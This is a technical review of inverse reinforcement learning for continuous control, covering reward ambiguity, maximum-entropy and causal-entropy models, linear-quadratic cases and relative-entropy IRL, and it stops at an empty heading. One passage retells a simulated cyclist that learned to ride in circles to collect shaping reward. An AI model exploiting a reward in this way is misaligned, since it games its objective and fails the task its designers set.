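# Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous control: maximum-entropy, relative-entropy and Gaussian-process methods and the evidence for them

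## Inferring a reward when states and actions are continuous

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an engineer might record a skilled operator guiding a robot arm to a cup, then use an IRL algorithm to search for a numerical score under which those movements were the best available. Control theorists call the same problem inverse optimal control. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) trace the name "inverse optimal control" to Kalman in 1964 and "inverse reinforcement learning" to Russell in 1998. They divide learning from demonstrations into methods that copy the behaviour directly and methods, such as IRL, that look for the objective behind it.

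Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a designer to write down a reward, which is often the hard part. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into congested traffic. A designer might reward the car for matching its neighbour's speed, and would then have to weigh that against the gaps in front and behind by trial and error. Inferring the reward from recorded driving could replace this tuning. In a well-known early application described in the survey, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights of a remote-controlled helicopter, then trained the helicopter on the resulting reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres.

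### The pieces of the problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. For a robot arm with two joints reaching for a cup in a fixed place, the state s consists of two joint angles and two angular velocities, and an action a is a pair of motor torques. The angles, velocities and torques all vary continuously. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability distribution of the next state s′ from the current state and action alone. The state must therefore include the velocities, because the angles don't show which way the arm is swinging.

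The reward R(s,a,s′) is a number attached to each step, and cost is the same thing with the sign reversed. A policy π(a|s) is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, whose discounted return is

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a unit of reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the average return from that state onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and finding one for a given reward is the forward problem.

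Many IRL methods build the reward from features, which are measurable quantities φ₁(s,a), φ₂(s,a) and so on. For the arm, these might be the distance from hand to cup, the squared torque, and the hand's speed near the cup. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …. A feature count is the discounted sum of one feature along a trajectory, so the return under a linear reward is the weighted sum of the feature counts. Two policies with the same average feature counts therefore have the same value, whatever the weights.

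A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the expert. Averaging feature counts over, for example, thirty recorded reaching movements estimates the counts that the expert's policy produces, even if the policy is unknown.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The inverse problem is to find a reward that explains an expert's policy or a set of demonstrations, given the rest of the Markov decision process. Without further constraints, far too many rewards fit.

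A constant reward fits any demonstrations because it makes every policy optimal. If every step gives reward c, every policy has the same return, c/(1−γ), including one that leaves the arm hanging. This assumes that all trajectories have the same length. If the task ended when the hand touched the cup, a positive constant would favour policies that delay the touch. Setting all feature weights to zero also makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their heuristic was to choose, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its alternatives.

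Such a rule disposes of constants easily enough. Potential shaping is more stubborn. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. The new return G′ is

G′ = Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]

= G + [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …]

= G − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum, all the potential terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which the policy cannot affect. This requires γ below 1 and a bounded Φ. If the trajectory stops after T steps, γ^T times the potential of the final state also remains, and the optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if that term is the same wherever the arm ends up.

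For the arm, let Φ be minus the distance from hand to cup. With γ close to 1, the added term rewards each centimetre gained and penalises each centimetre lost. An observer who sees only optimal reaching cannot tell whether the expert's reward contains this term. A toy problem in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows why the penalty for retreating matters. Each step of a bicycle has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every step towards the goal gets an extra 3 and steps away get nothing extra, a step forward followed by a step back yields 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever yields more than reaching the goal. If each step away also loses 3, the same loop yields −2, as it did under the original reward. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm's learning cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20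 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that any change to the reward other than such rescaling and shaping can alter which policies are optimal under some dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result on additive changes to cases where the analyst has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the dynamics.

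That theorem limits the ambiguity to a scale and a potential only for reward changes that preserve the optimal policy under all dynamics. An IRL algorithm usually has demonstrations from one set of dynamics, which leaves much more freedom in the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact extent of this freedom for finite state and action sets in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any function Ψ of the state, used as a value function, a reward has the same optimal actions as the expert's if, in every state s, the expected sum of the reward and the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for those actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. The shortfall can be any size, so an expert who never knocks the cup over or makes a slightly wasteful reach gives no evidence about whether knocking it over is a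 thousand times worse or barely worse.

### Why early methods kept solving the forward problem

To test a candidate reward, an algorithm needs to know what optimal behaviour under that reward would look like, so that it can compare the result with the demonstrations. Early methods found out by solving the forward problem afresh for each candidate. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), did this with a linear reward, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, lay out the loop:

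1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, stop and keep the policy whose feature counts best match the expert's.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for those weights, add the new optimal policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

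The stopping rule works because a policy whose feature counts are within ε of the expert's also has a value within ε of the expert's under every linear reward whose weights have length at most 1, including the expert's unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loop ends after a small number of rounds, but step 4 of each round takes a lot of computation.

Dynamic programming is the textbook way to solve the forward problem. It keeps a table with one value per state and updates each entry from the others. A state's value is the highest expected sum of reward and discounted next-state value that any available action gives. A finite table can't list every state when states are continuous. Dividing the state space into a grid makes the table finite, but Gammelli and colleagues note that n state variables with M levels each require Mⁿ evaluations at every stage.

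If each state dimension is divided into 20 levels, the two-joint arm's four dimensions produce 20⁴ = 160,000 cells, which a laptop can handle. A seven-joint arm, a common design for robots that work at a human's reach, has seven angles and seven velocities, so its 14 dimensions produce 20¹⁴ cells, or about 1.6×10¹⁸. A computer that updated a billion cells a second would need about 52 years to sweep the table once, and dynamic programming takes many sweeps. Each update also compares every action, and seven motors with 20 torque levels each allow 1.28 billion combinations.

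A grid of 20 levels is also coarse. If the levels cover a full turn, each one spans 18 degrees. At a reach of 70 centimetres, the hand moves about 22 centimetres within a single level, which is more than the width of a cup.

A few continuous problems have exact solutions, notably those with linear dynamics and quadratic cost. For the rest, reinforcement learning with sampled experience and a fitted value function can often produce a good policy without a grid. This helps only partly with the inverse problem because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the global optimum. When the policy computed in an IRL loop differs from the expert's, the candidate reward may be wrong or the solver may have stopped short of the optimum, and the mismatch looks the same in both cases. Much of the later work on continuous IRL tries to avoid the full forward problem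 or approximate it with less computation.

### Three different aims

What would count as success depends on what the reward is for, and the literature often runs three purposes together.

One aim is to imitate the expert's policy. The engineer wants an arm that reaches as well as the operator does, and cares about the reward only as a means to that. Behavioural cloning does this without a reward, by fitting a map from states to actions, but its small errors can carry the arm into states that the operator never visited. Abbeel and Ng used IRL instead, and stated that their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward but would still perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that reward. Ambiguity in the reward is harmless for this aim because any reward that leads to the right policy will do.

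A more demanding aim is to find a reward under which the expert is optimal. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in this form and characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, a useful version needs a stricter requirement, such as that the expert's actions be strictly better than the alternatives. A reward that meets this requirement compactly describes the expert's behaviour in one environment, but it may not reflect what the expert cares about.

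Another aim is to recover the expert's own reward. Ramachandran and Amir separated this aim from policy learning in 2007, citing preference elicitation as a case where the goal is to know the reward itself. The difference shows when the surroundings change. Suppose a box stands between the arm and the cup, and the operator always swings round it. The operator's motion is optimal under a reward for reaching the cup with a penalty for collisions, and also under a reward for following that particular arc. If the box is removed, an arm trained on the first reward goes straight to the cup, while one trained on the second still goes round.

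Transfer depends on this third aim, and the ambiguity makes it hard to achieve. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward may depend on the next state, a perfectly known policy from one environment can leave the expected reward completely undetermined wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. For example, if a given torque has always moved a robot arm to the same position, the reward for landing anywhere else has never affected a decision. That reward starts to matter when a motor weakens and the same torque moves the arm elsewhere. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, for a standard model of an expert who acts with some randomness.

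The aim also determines which measurements count as evidence. Arora and Doshi consider several. Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one is misleading, because two rewards can differ everywhere and still have the same optimal policy. Counting the states where the learned policy departs from the expert's can understate a failure, since one wrong action at the moment of grasping may ruin the whole reach. They favour the loss in value, which is how much lower the learned policy's value is than the expert's when both are scored by the true reward. This measure requires knowing the true reward, so it suits simulated tasks whose reward the experimenter wrote. A small loss in the environment of the demonstrations is good evidence of imitation but weak evidence that the algorithm has found the expert's own reward. A test under changed dynamics gives much stronger evidence of that.

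In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) claimed that earlier methods for continuous spaces "rely on heuristic arguments and empirical results" and provide no theoretical guarantees. They included methods that model the reward with a neural network or a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) in this criticism. To their knowledge, their own algorithm was the first for continuous IRL with formal guarantees on correctness, the number of samples it needs and its computing time.

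## The maximum-entropy model of an expert

Abbeel and Ng's method searches for behaviour that matches the expert's feature counts, but many policies usually match them. Because human demonstrations are imperfect, matching them often requires a random mixture of policies rather than a single optimal one. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observed that the earlier method had no rule for choosing among such mixtures. They modelled the expert as a probability distribution over whole trajectories and chose the distribution by Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle of maximum entropy.

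Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution P over trajectories τ it equals

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

which is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Under Jaynes's principle, the analyst takes the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the known facts. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the facts don't supply.

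### From feature counts to probabilities

Suppose for now that the dynamics are deterministic and that there are finitely many possible trajectories, all with the same number of steps. Let f(τ) be the list of feature counts along τ, left undiscounted to keep the formulas short, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy model is the P that maximises H(P) while its average feature counts, Σ P(τ) f(τ), equal f̃ and its probabilities add to one.

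The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the results to the objective. With a list of multipliers θ for the feature counts and a single multiplier λ for the total probability, this gives the Lagrangian

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·[Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃] + λ[Σ P(τ) − 1].

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives exp(θ·f(τ)) times exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every trajectory, so it can only be the number that makes the probabilities add to one. Hence

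P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

The multipliers θ act as the weights in a linear reward, so θ·f(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The normalising sum Z is called the partition function.

### Fitting the weights

The weights still have to be found. The average log-probability of the demonstrations under the model is

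L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

Differentiating log Z gives Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z, which is the model's own average feature count. The gradient of L is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or observed minus expected feature counts. If the operator's hand spends more time near the cup than the model's trajectories do, the weight on that feature goes up. The climb ends when the two sets of counts agree, so the distribution that maximises entropy under the constraints also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, matched counts also mean equal average reward, whatever the expert's true weights.

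For a small example, take three possible trajectories and one feature, with counts of 0, 1 and 2, and let the demonstrated average be 1.5. Many distributions have this average. An expert might split evenly between the second and third trajectories, or take the first a quarter of the time and the third otherwise. To find the maximum-entropy answer, write x for exp(θ). The three trajectories then have weights 1, x and x², and the matching condition is

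(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5.

This simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0, so x ≈ 2.30 and θ ≈ 0.83. The probabilities are about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. Their entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the even split and 0.56 for the other alternative. Gradient ascent reaches the same answer without solving the quadratic. At θ = 0 all three trajectories are equally likely, so the expected count is 1 and the gradient is 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ moves to 0.5, then 0.68, then 0.76, and converges towards 0.83.

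L is concave, because its second derivative is minus the variance of the feature count under the model (minus the covariance matrix if there are several features), and a variance is never negative. Any point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global maximum, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower one. The weights at the maximum are unique unless some weighted sum of the features is the same on every trajectory. For example, time near the cup and time away from it always add up to the length of the movement, so raising both weights equally changes no probability.

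If the demonstrated average in the example were exactly 2, the expert would always take the best trajectory, and no finite θ would reproduce that. L would keep rising as θ grew. The usual remedy is to match the feature counts only approximately, which is reasonable because thirty demonstrations only estimate the true average. Ziebart and colleagues, citing earlier work by Dudík and Schapire, note that this slack is equivalent to a penalty on the size of the weights. In the example, a slack of 0.1 gives a θ of about 2.4.

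Unlike a perfectly optimal expert, this one behaves differently when the reward is scaled up. Doubling θ from 0.83 to 1.67 would change the probabilities to 0.03, 0.15 and 0.82, so the data determine the scale. But the scale reflects both how much the expert cares about the feature and how carefully the expert acts, and trajectories alone can't separate the two. Potential shaping also leaves the reward ambiguous. Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it leaves the policy of this kind of partly random expert unchanged, just as it does for an optimal one. So although the principle of maximum entropy picks out one distribution over behaviour, more than one reward can produce that distribution.

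### Rewards that are not linear in features

A linear reward is limited by the features chosen for it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network to remove this limit. For a general reward R with parameters θ, the average log-likelihood is still the average reward of the demonstrations minus log Z. Its gradient is the average of ∇R over the demonstrations minus its average under the model.

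L is no longer guaranteed to be concave, because its second derivative now also includes the average curvature of R in the demonstrations minus its average curvature under the model. This difference is zero for a linear reward, but for other rewards it can be positive and outweigh the variance. Suppose the weight in the three-trajectory example is θ² instead of θ, much as a neural network multiplies together the weights of successive layers. L then has a minimum at θ = 0, between maxima at about −0.91 and 0.91, and gradient ascent started at zero never moves. Both maxima give the same reward in this example, but with a network of thousands of parameters, L can have maxima of different quality, so the result may depend on where the search begins.

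The argument for the model is also weaker when the reward is nonlinear. Without a fixed list of features to match, the fitted distribution is no longer the highest-entropy one that agrees with known averages, and the guarantee of matching the expert's performance under every linear reward no longer holds. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge this but add that nonlinear rewards appear to work well in practice.

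### Predicting taxi routes

The 2008 experiments used a linear reward and a finite set of states. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and described each route with 22 features, such as the miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the reward weights on a fifth of the usable trips. For each of 7,403 other trips, they gave the model the start and destination and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

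| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated route beat the alternatives by a margin. The action-based model, which Ramachandran and Amir had used, chooses randomly at each junction, with each turn's probability proportional to the exponential of the best reward still attainable after it. The maximum-entropy model's lead over the action-based model is statistically significant but only about one to two percentage points. The test also measures only prediction, so it can't show whether the model recovered the drivers' true reward, which nobody knows.

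The two probabilistic models assign different probabilities to routes that overlap. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The action-based model splits evenly at the first junction, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect, because equally good routes should be equally likely. But treating whole trajectories equally can also give odd results. If the two overlapping routes differed only by a detour round one block, most people would think of them as one route, yet the maximum-entropy model would still predict that two thirds of drivers take one or the other.

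### Where the formula fails under random dynamics

In the road model, a given turn always leads to the same road. Many tasks involve chance, and the 2008 paper extended the formula to them by an approximation. Imagine fixing the result of every chance event in advance. The problem is then deterministic, and the earlier formula applies, with a partition function that depends on the results. Averaging over all possible results gives a distribution for the random problem, but this is generally too hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same whatever chance brings. This leads to

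P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × [product of P(s′|s,a) along τ] / Z.

Suppose a driver chooses once between a main road and a shortcut. The main road gives a reward of 1. The shortcut gives 3 if it is clear and −1 if it is blocked, with equal chance, so its expected reward is also 1. The formula gives the main road a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the shortcut a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻¹ ≈ 10.23, so the driver should take the shortcut with probability 10.23/12.95, or 79%.

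Nearly all of the shortcut's weight comes from the outcome in which it is clear, so in the resulting distribution it is clear on 98% of the trips that use it. The real figure is 50%, and the driver cannot change it. The assumption that Z is constant is badly wrong here, because Z is about 22.8 when the shortcut is clear and 3.1 when it is blocked. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes the fault as letting the agent choose its next state by accepting a penalty equal to the log-probability of getting there. For a fifty-fifty event the penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is small compared with a reward of 3.

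Gleave and Toyer give a starker example. One path always leads to a reward of 1 in two steps, while a shortcut leads in one step to a reward of 1 or −100 with equal probability. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5, but the formula favours the shortcut if the discount factor is small enough.

The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose an observer records a driver who takes each road half the time, and fits a single weight on the payoff. The trajectory formula gives a fitted weight of exactly zero, as if the driver were indifferent to the payoff. But the roads have the same average payoff, so even a driver who cares a great deal about it has no reason to prefer either one, and the weight cannot be inferred from these choices.

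### Maximum causal entropy

The correction, which Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, a doctoral thesis, and the paper with Bagnell and Dey set out, is to count only the randomness that belongs to the expert. Causal entropy is the sum over time steps of the entropy of each action given the states and actions up to that moment:

H(A‖S) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

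The entropy of whole trajectories equals this quantity plus the entropy of the state transitions. A policy that maximises expected reward plus the total entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes. In the driver's case, it would take the shortcut two times in three, only because the shortcut has two equally likely outcomes.

Maximising causal entropy subject to matched feature counts leads to a recursion that runs backwards in time. At the last step, the policy must maximise expected reward plus the entropy of one action. The Lagrangian calculation above gives action probabilities proportional to exp(reward), and the maximum it attains is the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials. One step earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the average of this maximum over the possible next states, and the same calculation applies again. The result is the soft Bellman equations:

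Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + E[V(s′) | s,a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Here φ(s,a) contains the features of a single step, V is zero once the trajectory has ended, and Q and V depend on how many steps remain. With discounting, γ multiplies the expectation. Replacing the log of summed exponentials with an ordinary maximum gives the equations of standard dynamic programming, with V as the optimal value. Because of this resemblance, Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat) justified" to read θ as the weights of a reward.

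For the driver, Q is 1 for the main road and ½(3) + ½(−1) = 1 for the shortcut. V is log(2e) ≈ 1.69, so the driver takes each road with probability exp(1 − 1.69) ≈ 50%. The trajectory formula gives the shortcut a higher value, log(½e³ + ½e⁻¹) ≈ 2.33, because it exponentiates the rewards before averaging over chance, rather than after averaging as the soft Bellman equations do. This gives too much weight to the lucky outcome.

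The gradient used in fitting is still observed minus expected feature counts, but the expectation is now taken under π and the true dynamics. When the demonstrations reflect the true odds of chance events, Gleave and Toyer show that the average log-likelihood is the demonstrated return minus the soft value V of the starting state, plus a constant. For a linear reward, V is the maximum over all policies of an expression linear in θ, so V is convex and the log-likelihood is concave. In a small sample, chance events won't occur at their true frequencies, and the exact log-likelihood of the recorded actions may not be concave. Matching feature counts under the known dynamics avoids this problem.

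Maximum causal entropy also has a guarantee for prediction. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, and an adversary chooses the expert's policy from those with the observed feature counts. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurs. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case average loss. In a test with three agents chasing or avoiding each other on a four-by-four grid, where attempted moves often failed, it consistently predicted held-out actions better than a model that handled chance as the 2008 method did. The framework predicts behaviour for a supposed goal, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses it outside IRL to measure how well the pursuit of a given goal explains a system's actions.

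### Another derivation of the 2008 formula

The trajectory formula turns out to have an exact derivation as well. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from q(τ), the product of the starting-state probability and the transition probabilities along τ, leaving out the expert's choices. Among all distributions that match the feature counts, they take the one with the smallest relative entropy to q,

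Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/q(τ)].

The Lagrangian step now gives P(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z, the formula that the 2008 paper reached by approximation. If the dynamics are deterministic, q is the same for every possible trajectory from a given start, so the problem reduces to maximum entropy.

This justifies the formula as the solution of a stated problem, but the driver still takes the shortcut 79% of the time, because relative entropy penalizes departures of P from the true odds of a chance event without forbidding them. The reformulation is more useful for connecting methods, since replacing q with the trajectory distribution of a chosen baseline policy gives relative-entropy IRL.

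Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximated its gradient, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better in experiments, so the size of an IRL error can depend on the numerical method as well as on the model of the expert.

### The partition function in continuous spaces

Every version of the model needs a sum over trajectories. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, action sequences. In a finite problem, dynamic programming avoids listing them. Snoswell and colleagues' algorithm, for example, moves forward through time, storing for each state the total weight of all partial trajectories that end there. It computes each new total from the previous ones, and adding up the totals at the end gives Z. Its running time is proportional to the length of the trajectories. The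 soft Bellman equations work backwards instead, and Gleave and Toyer show that Z equals exp V(s₀) for deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state.

When states and actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral,

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(R(τ)) dτ.

For a 100-step movement with one torque per joint at each step, the integral has 200 dimensions for the two-joint arm and 700 for the seven-joint arm. Computing Z through V instead requires evaluating log ∫ exp Q(s,a) da at every state, which for seven joints again means a table with 20¹⁴ cells. Z and the expected feature counts in the gradient must also be recomputed whenever θ changes. Gleave and Toyer point out that evaluating Z is as hard as solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem to optimality. The maximum-entropy model therefore specifies which behaviour to predict for a given reward, but fitting it still requires solving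 a softened form of the forward problem.

Continuous actions raise two further difficulties. The integral may be infinite, as it is when the reward is zero and torques have no upper limit. The "least committed" distribution also depends on which variable the analyst uses to describe the action, because a distribution that is uniform over torques is not uniform over squared torques.

Methods for continuous spaces differ mainly in how they approximate this integral. Some use a weighted sample of trajectories, while the Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian fitted around one trajectory. Proofs that such procedures converge came later than most of the methods.

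### Linear dynamics and quadratic cost

The integral has a closed form in one important continuous problem. In a simple example, a hand slides along a rail at distance s from a cup. A command a moves the hand to s′ = s + a + Gaussian noise. The reward at each step is −(qs² + ra²), where q and r are the unknown weights on distance and effort.

Suppose that the soft value at the next step is −ps′² plus a constant. Averaging over the noise only changes the constant, so

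Q(s,a) = −qs² − ra² − p(s + a)² + constant.

As a function of a, exp Q is a Gaussian bell curve, and the area under such a curve has a known formula. Integrating gives

V(s) = −[q + pr/(p + r)]s² + constant,

which is again quadratic. A single number, p, therefore carries all the information from one step back to the one before. The action has a Gaussian distribution with mean −ps/(p + r) and variance 1/(2(p + r)).

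With q = r = 1 and a long horizon, p settles at about 1.62. The expert then closes 62% of the distance at each step on average, and its movements vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.44. If both weights double, the average response stays the same and the standard deviation falls to 0.31. The ratio of the weights can therefore be inferred from the average response, and their scale from the scatter around it. The average response equals that of the optimal controller for the same cost.

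With several state variables, p becomes a matrix, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey give the corresponding recursion. For 14 state variables, the matrix has 105 distinct entries, whereas a table would need 20¹⁴ cells. The features are products of pairs of state or action variables. They applied this to a simulated helicopter with linearised dynamics. The training data were five hovering flights of 100 steps, made imperfect by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Controllers optimised for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. Maximum-margin planning did poorly because no cost made the noisy flights optimal. The simulation favoured the maximum-entropy method in that its true cost was quadratic, as the model assumes.

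Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015), in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, applied the same mathematics to human hand movements from 120 depth-camera videos. The state consisted of the hand's position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, plus a constant. They fitted a separate cost function for each of nine activities, such as reaching, eating and opening a jar, and used these to infer from a partial movement what the person was doing and where the hand was heading. They chose the linear-quadratic form for its speed but noted that many tasks have nonlinear dynamics or non-quadratic costs.

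An engineer who knows the cost function can often solve a nonlinear forward problem as a series of linear-quadratic ones around successive trajectories. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, caution that linear-quadratic methods are harder to extend to nonlinear inverse problems. A quadratic cost fitted near one demonstrated path may be badly wrong elsewhere. It also implies a single bell-shaped cluster of trajectories around the best one. If a box stands between the arm and the cup, and the operator passes it sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the centre of that cluster can run through the box.

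## Staying close to a baseline policy: relative-entropy IRL

Outside the linear-quadratic case, fitting the maximum-entropy model requires integrating over every possible trajectory. It is easier to run some policy many times and estimate the integrals from the resulting trajectories. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) built an algorithm on this idea in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It needs no model of the dynamics and doesn't solve the forward problem while fitting the reward. The engineer only has to run the robot, or a simulator of it, and know how likely the policy was to choose each action.

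### The optimisation problem

The method starts from a baseline policy, which could be as simple as choosing torques uniformly at random within the motors' limits. Let Q(τ) be the probability that this policy, acting in the real dynamics, produces the trajectory τ. Among all distributions P over trajectories of H steps, the method looks for the one with the smallest relative entropy to Q, subject to a constraint for each feature i:

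|Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̃ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ.

As before, fᵢ(τ) is the feature count along τ and f̃ᵢ is its average over the demonstrations. The threshold εᵢ allows for the error in estimating f̃ᵢ from only a few demonstrations. The problem does not require the expert to be optimal. The horizon must be finite because the distribution on whole paths generally becomes ill-defined over an infinite horizon, as Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*.

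With a multiplier θᵢ for each feature and η for the total probability, the Lagrangian is

Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ)/Q(τ)] − Σ θᵢ[Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̃ᵢ] − Σ |θᵢ|εᵢ + η[Σ P(τ) − 1].

Setting its derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero, as for the maximum-entropy model, gives

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

Each trajectory keeps its baseline probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward. Substituting this P into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the weights alone, called the dual:

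g(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ) − Σ |θᵢ|εᵢ.

The best weights maximise g. Like the log-likelihood in the maximum-entropy model, this function is concave. Its slope in the direction of θᵢ is

f̃ᵢ − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢεᵢ,

where αᵢ is 1 if θᵢ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. The first two terms are the familiar observed minus expected feature counts, and the third pulls every weight towards zero. If the other weights already bring a feature's expected count within εᵢ of the demonstrated one, that feature gets a weight of exactly zero.

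### What the baseline builds into the reward

The probability Q(τ) is a product D(τ)U(τ). D(τ) collects the probabilities of the starting state and the transitions, and U(τ) collects the baseline's probabilities for the actions. Moving U inside the exponential gives

P(τ) = D(τ) exp(θ·f(τ) + ln U(τ)) / Z(θ).

The baseline policy π_b therefore works like a second reward of ln π_b(a|s) at each step. Levine (2018) similarly notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that a model can absorb any non-uniform prior over actions into its reward. If the baseline is uniform, the extra reward is the same for every action and changes nothing. Snoswell and colleagues note that for trajectories of equal length, the 2008 maximum-entropy model is relative-entropy IRL with a uniform baseline.

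With any other baseline, the learned weights describe how the expert differs from the baseline. Suppose the baseline draws each torque a from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Its log-probability is −2a² plus a constant, so it already contains a penalty of 2 per unit of squared torque. Now suppose the expert's behaviour fits a maximum-entropy model with a penalty of 1 per unit of squared torque. Ignoring discounting, the method has to learn a weight of +1 to turn −2a² into −a². An engineer who kept the learned reward but dropped the baseline would therefore be rewarding the arm for using more torque.

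If the baseline is the operator's own policy, the expected counts already match the operator's, so every weight is zero up to sampling error, whatever the operator cares about. A baseline close to the operator's policy makes sampling easier but leaves less of the behaviour for the reward to explain.

A baseline also helps with two difficulties that continuous actions cause for the maximum-entropy model. First, Q is a proper probability distribution, so Z equals 1 when θ is zero, and the fitting at least starts from a finite integral. Second, relative entropy is the same whether the analyst records an action as a torque or as the acceleration it causes. The analyst still has to decide what counts as undirected behaviour, but choosing a baseline makes that decision explicit.

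### Estimating the gradient without a model

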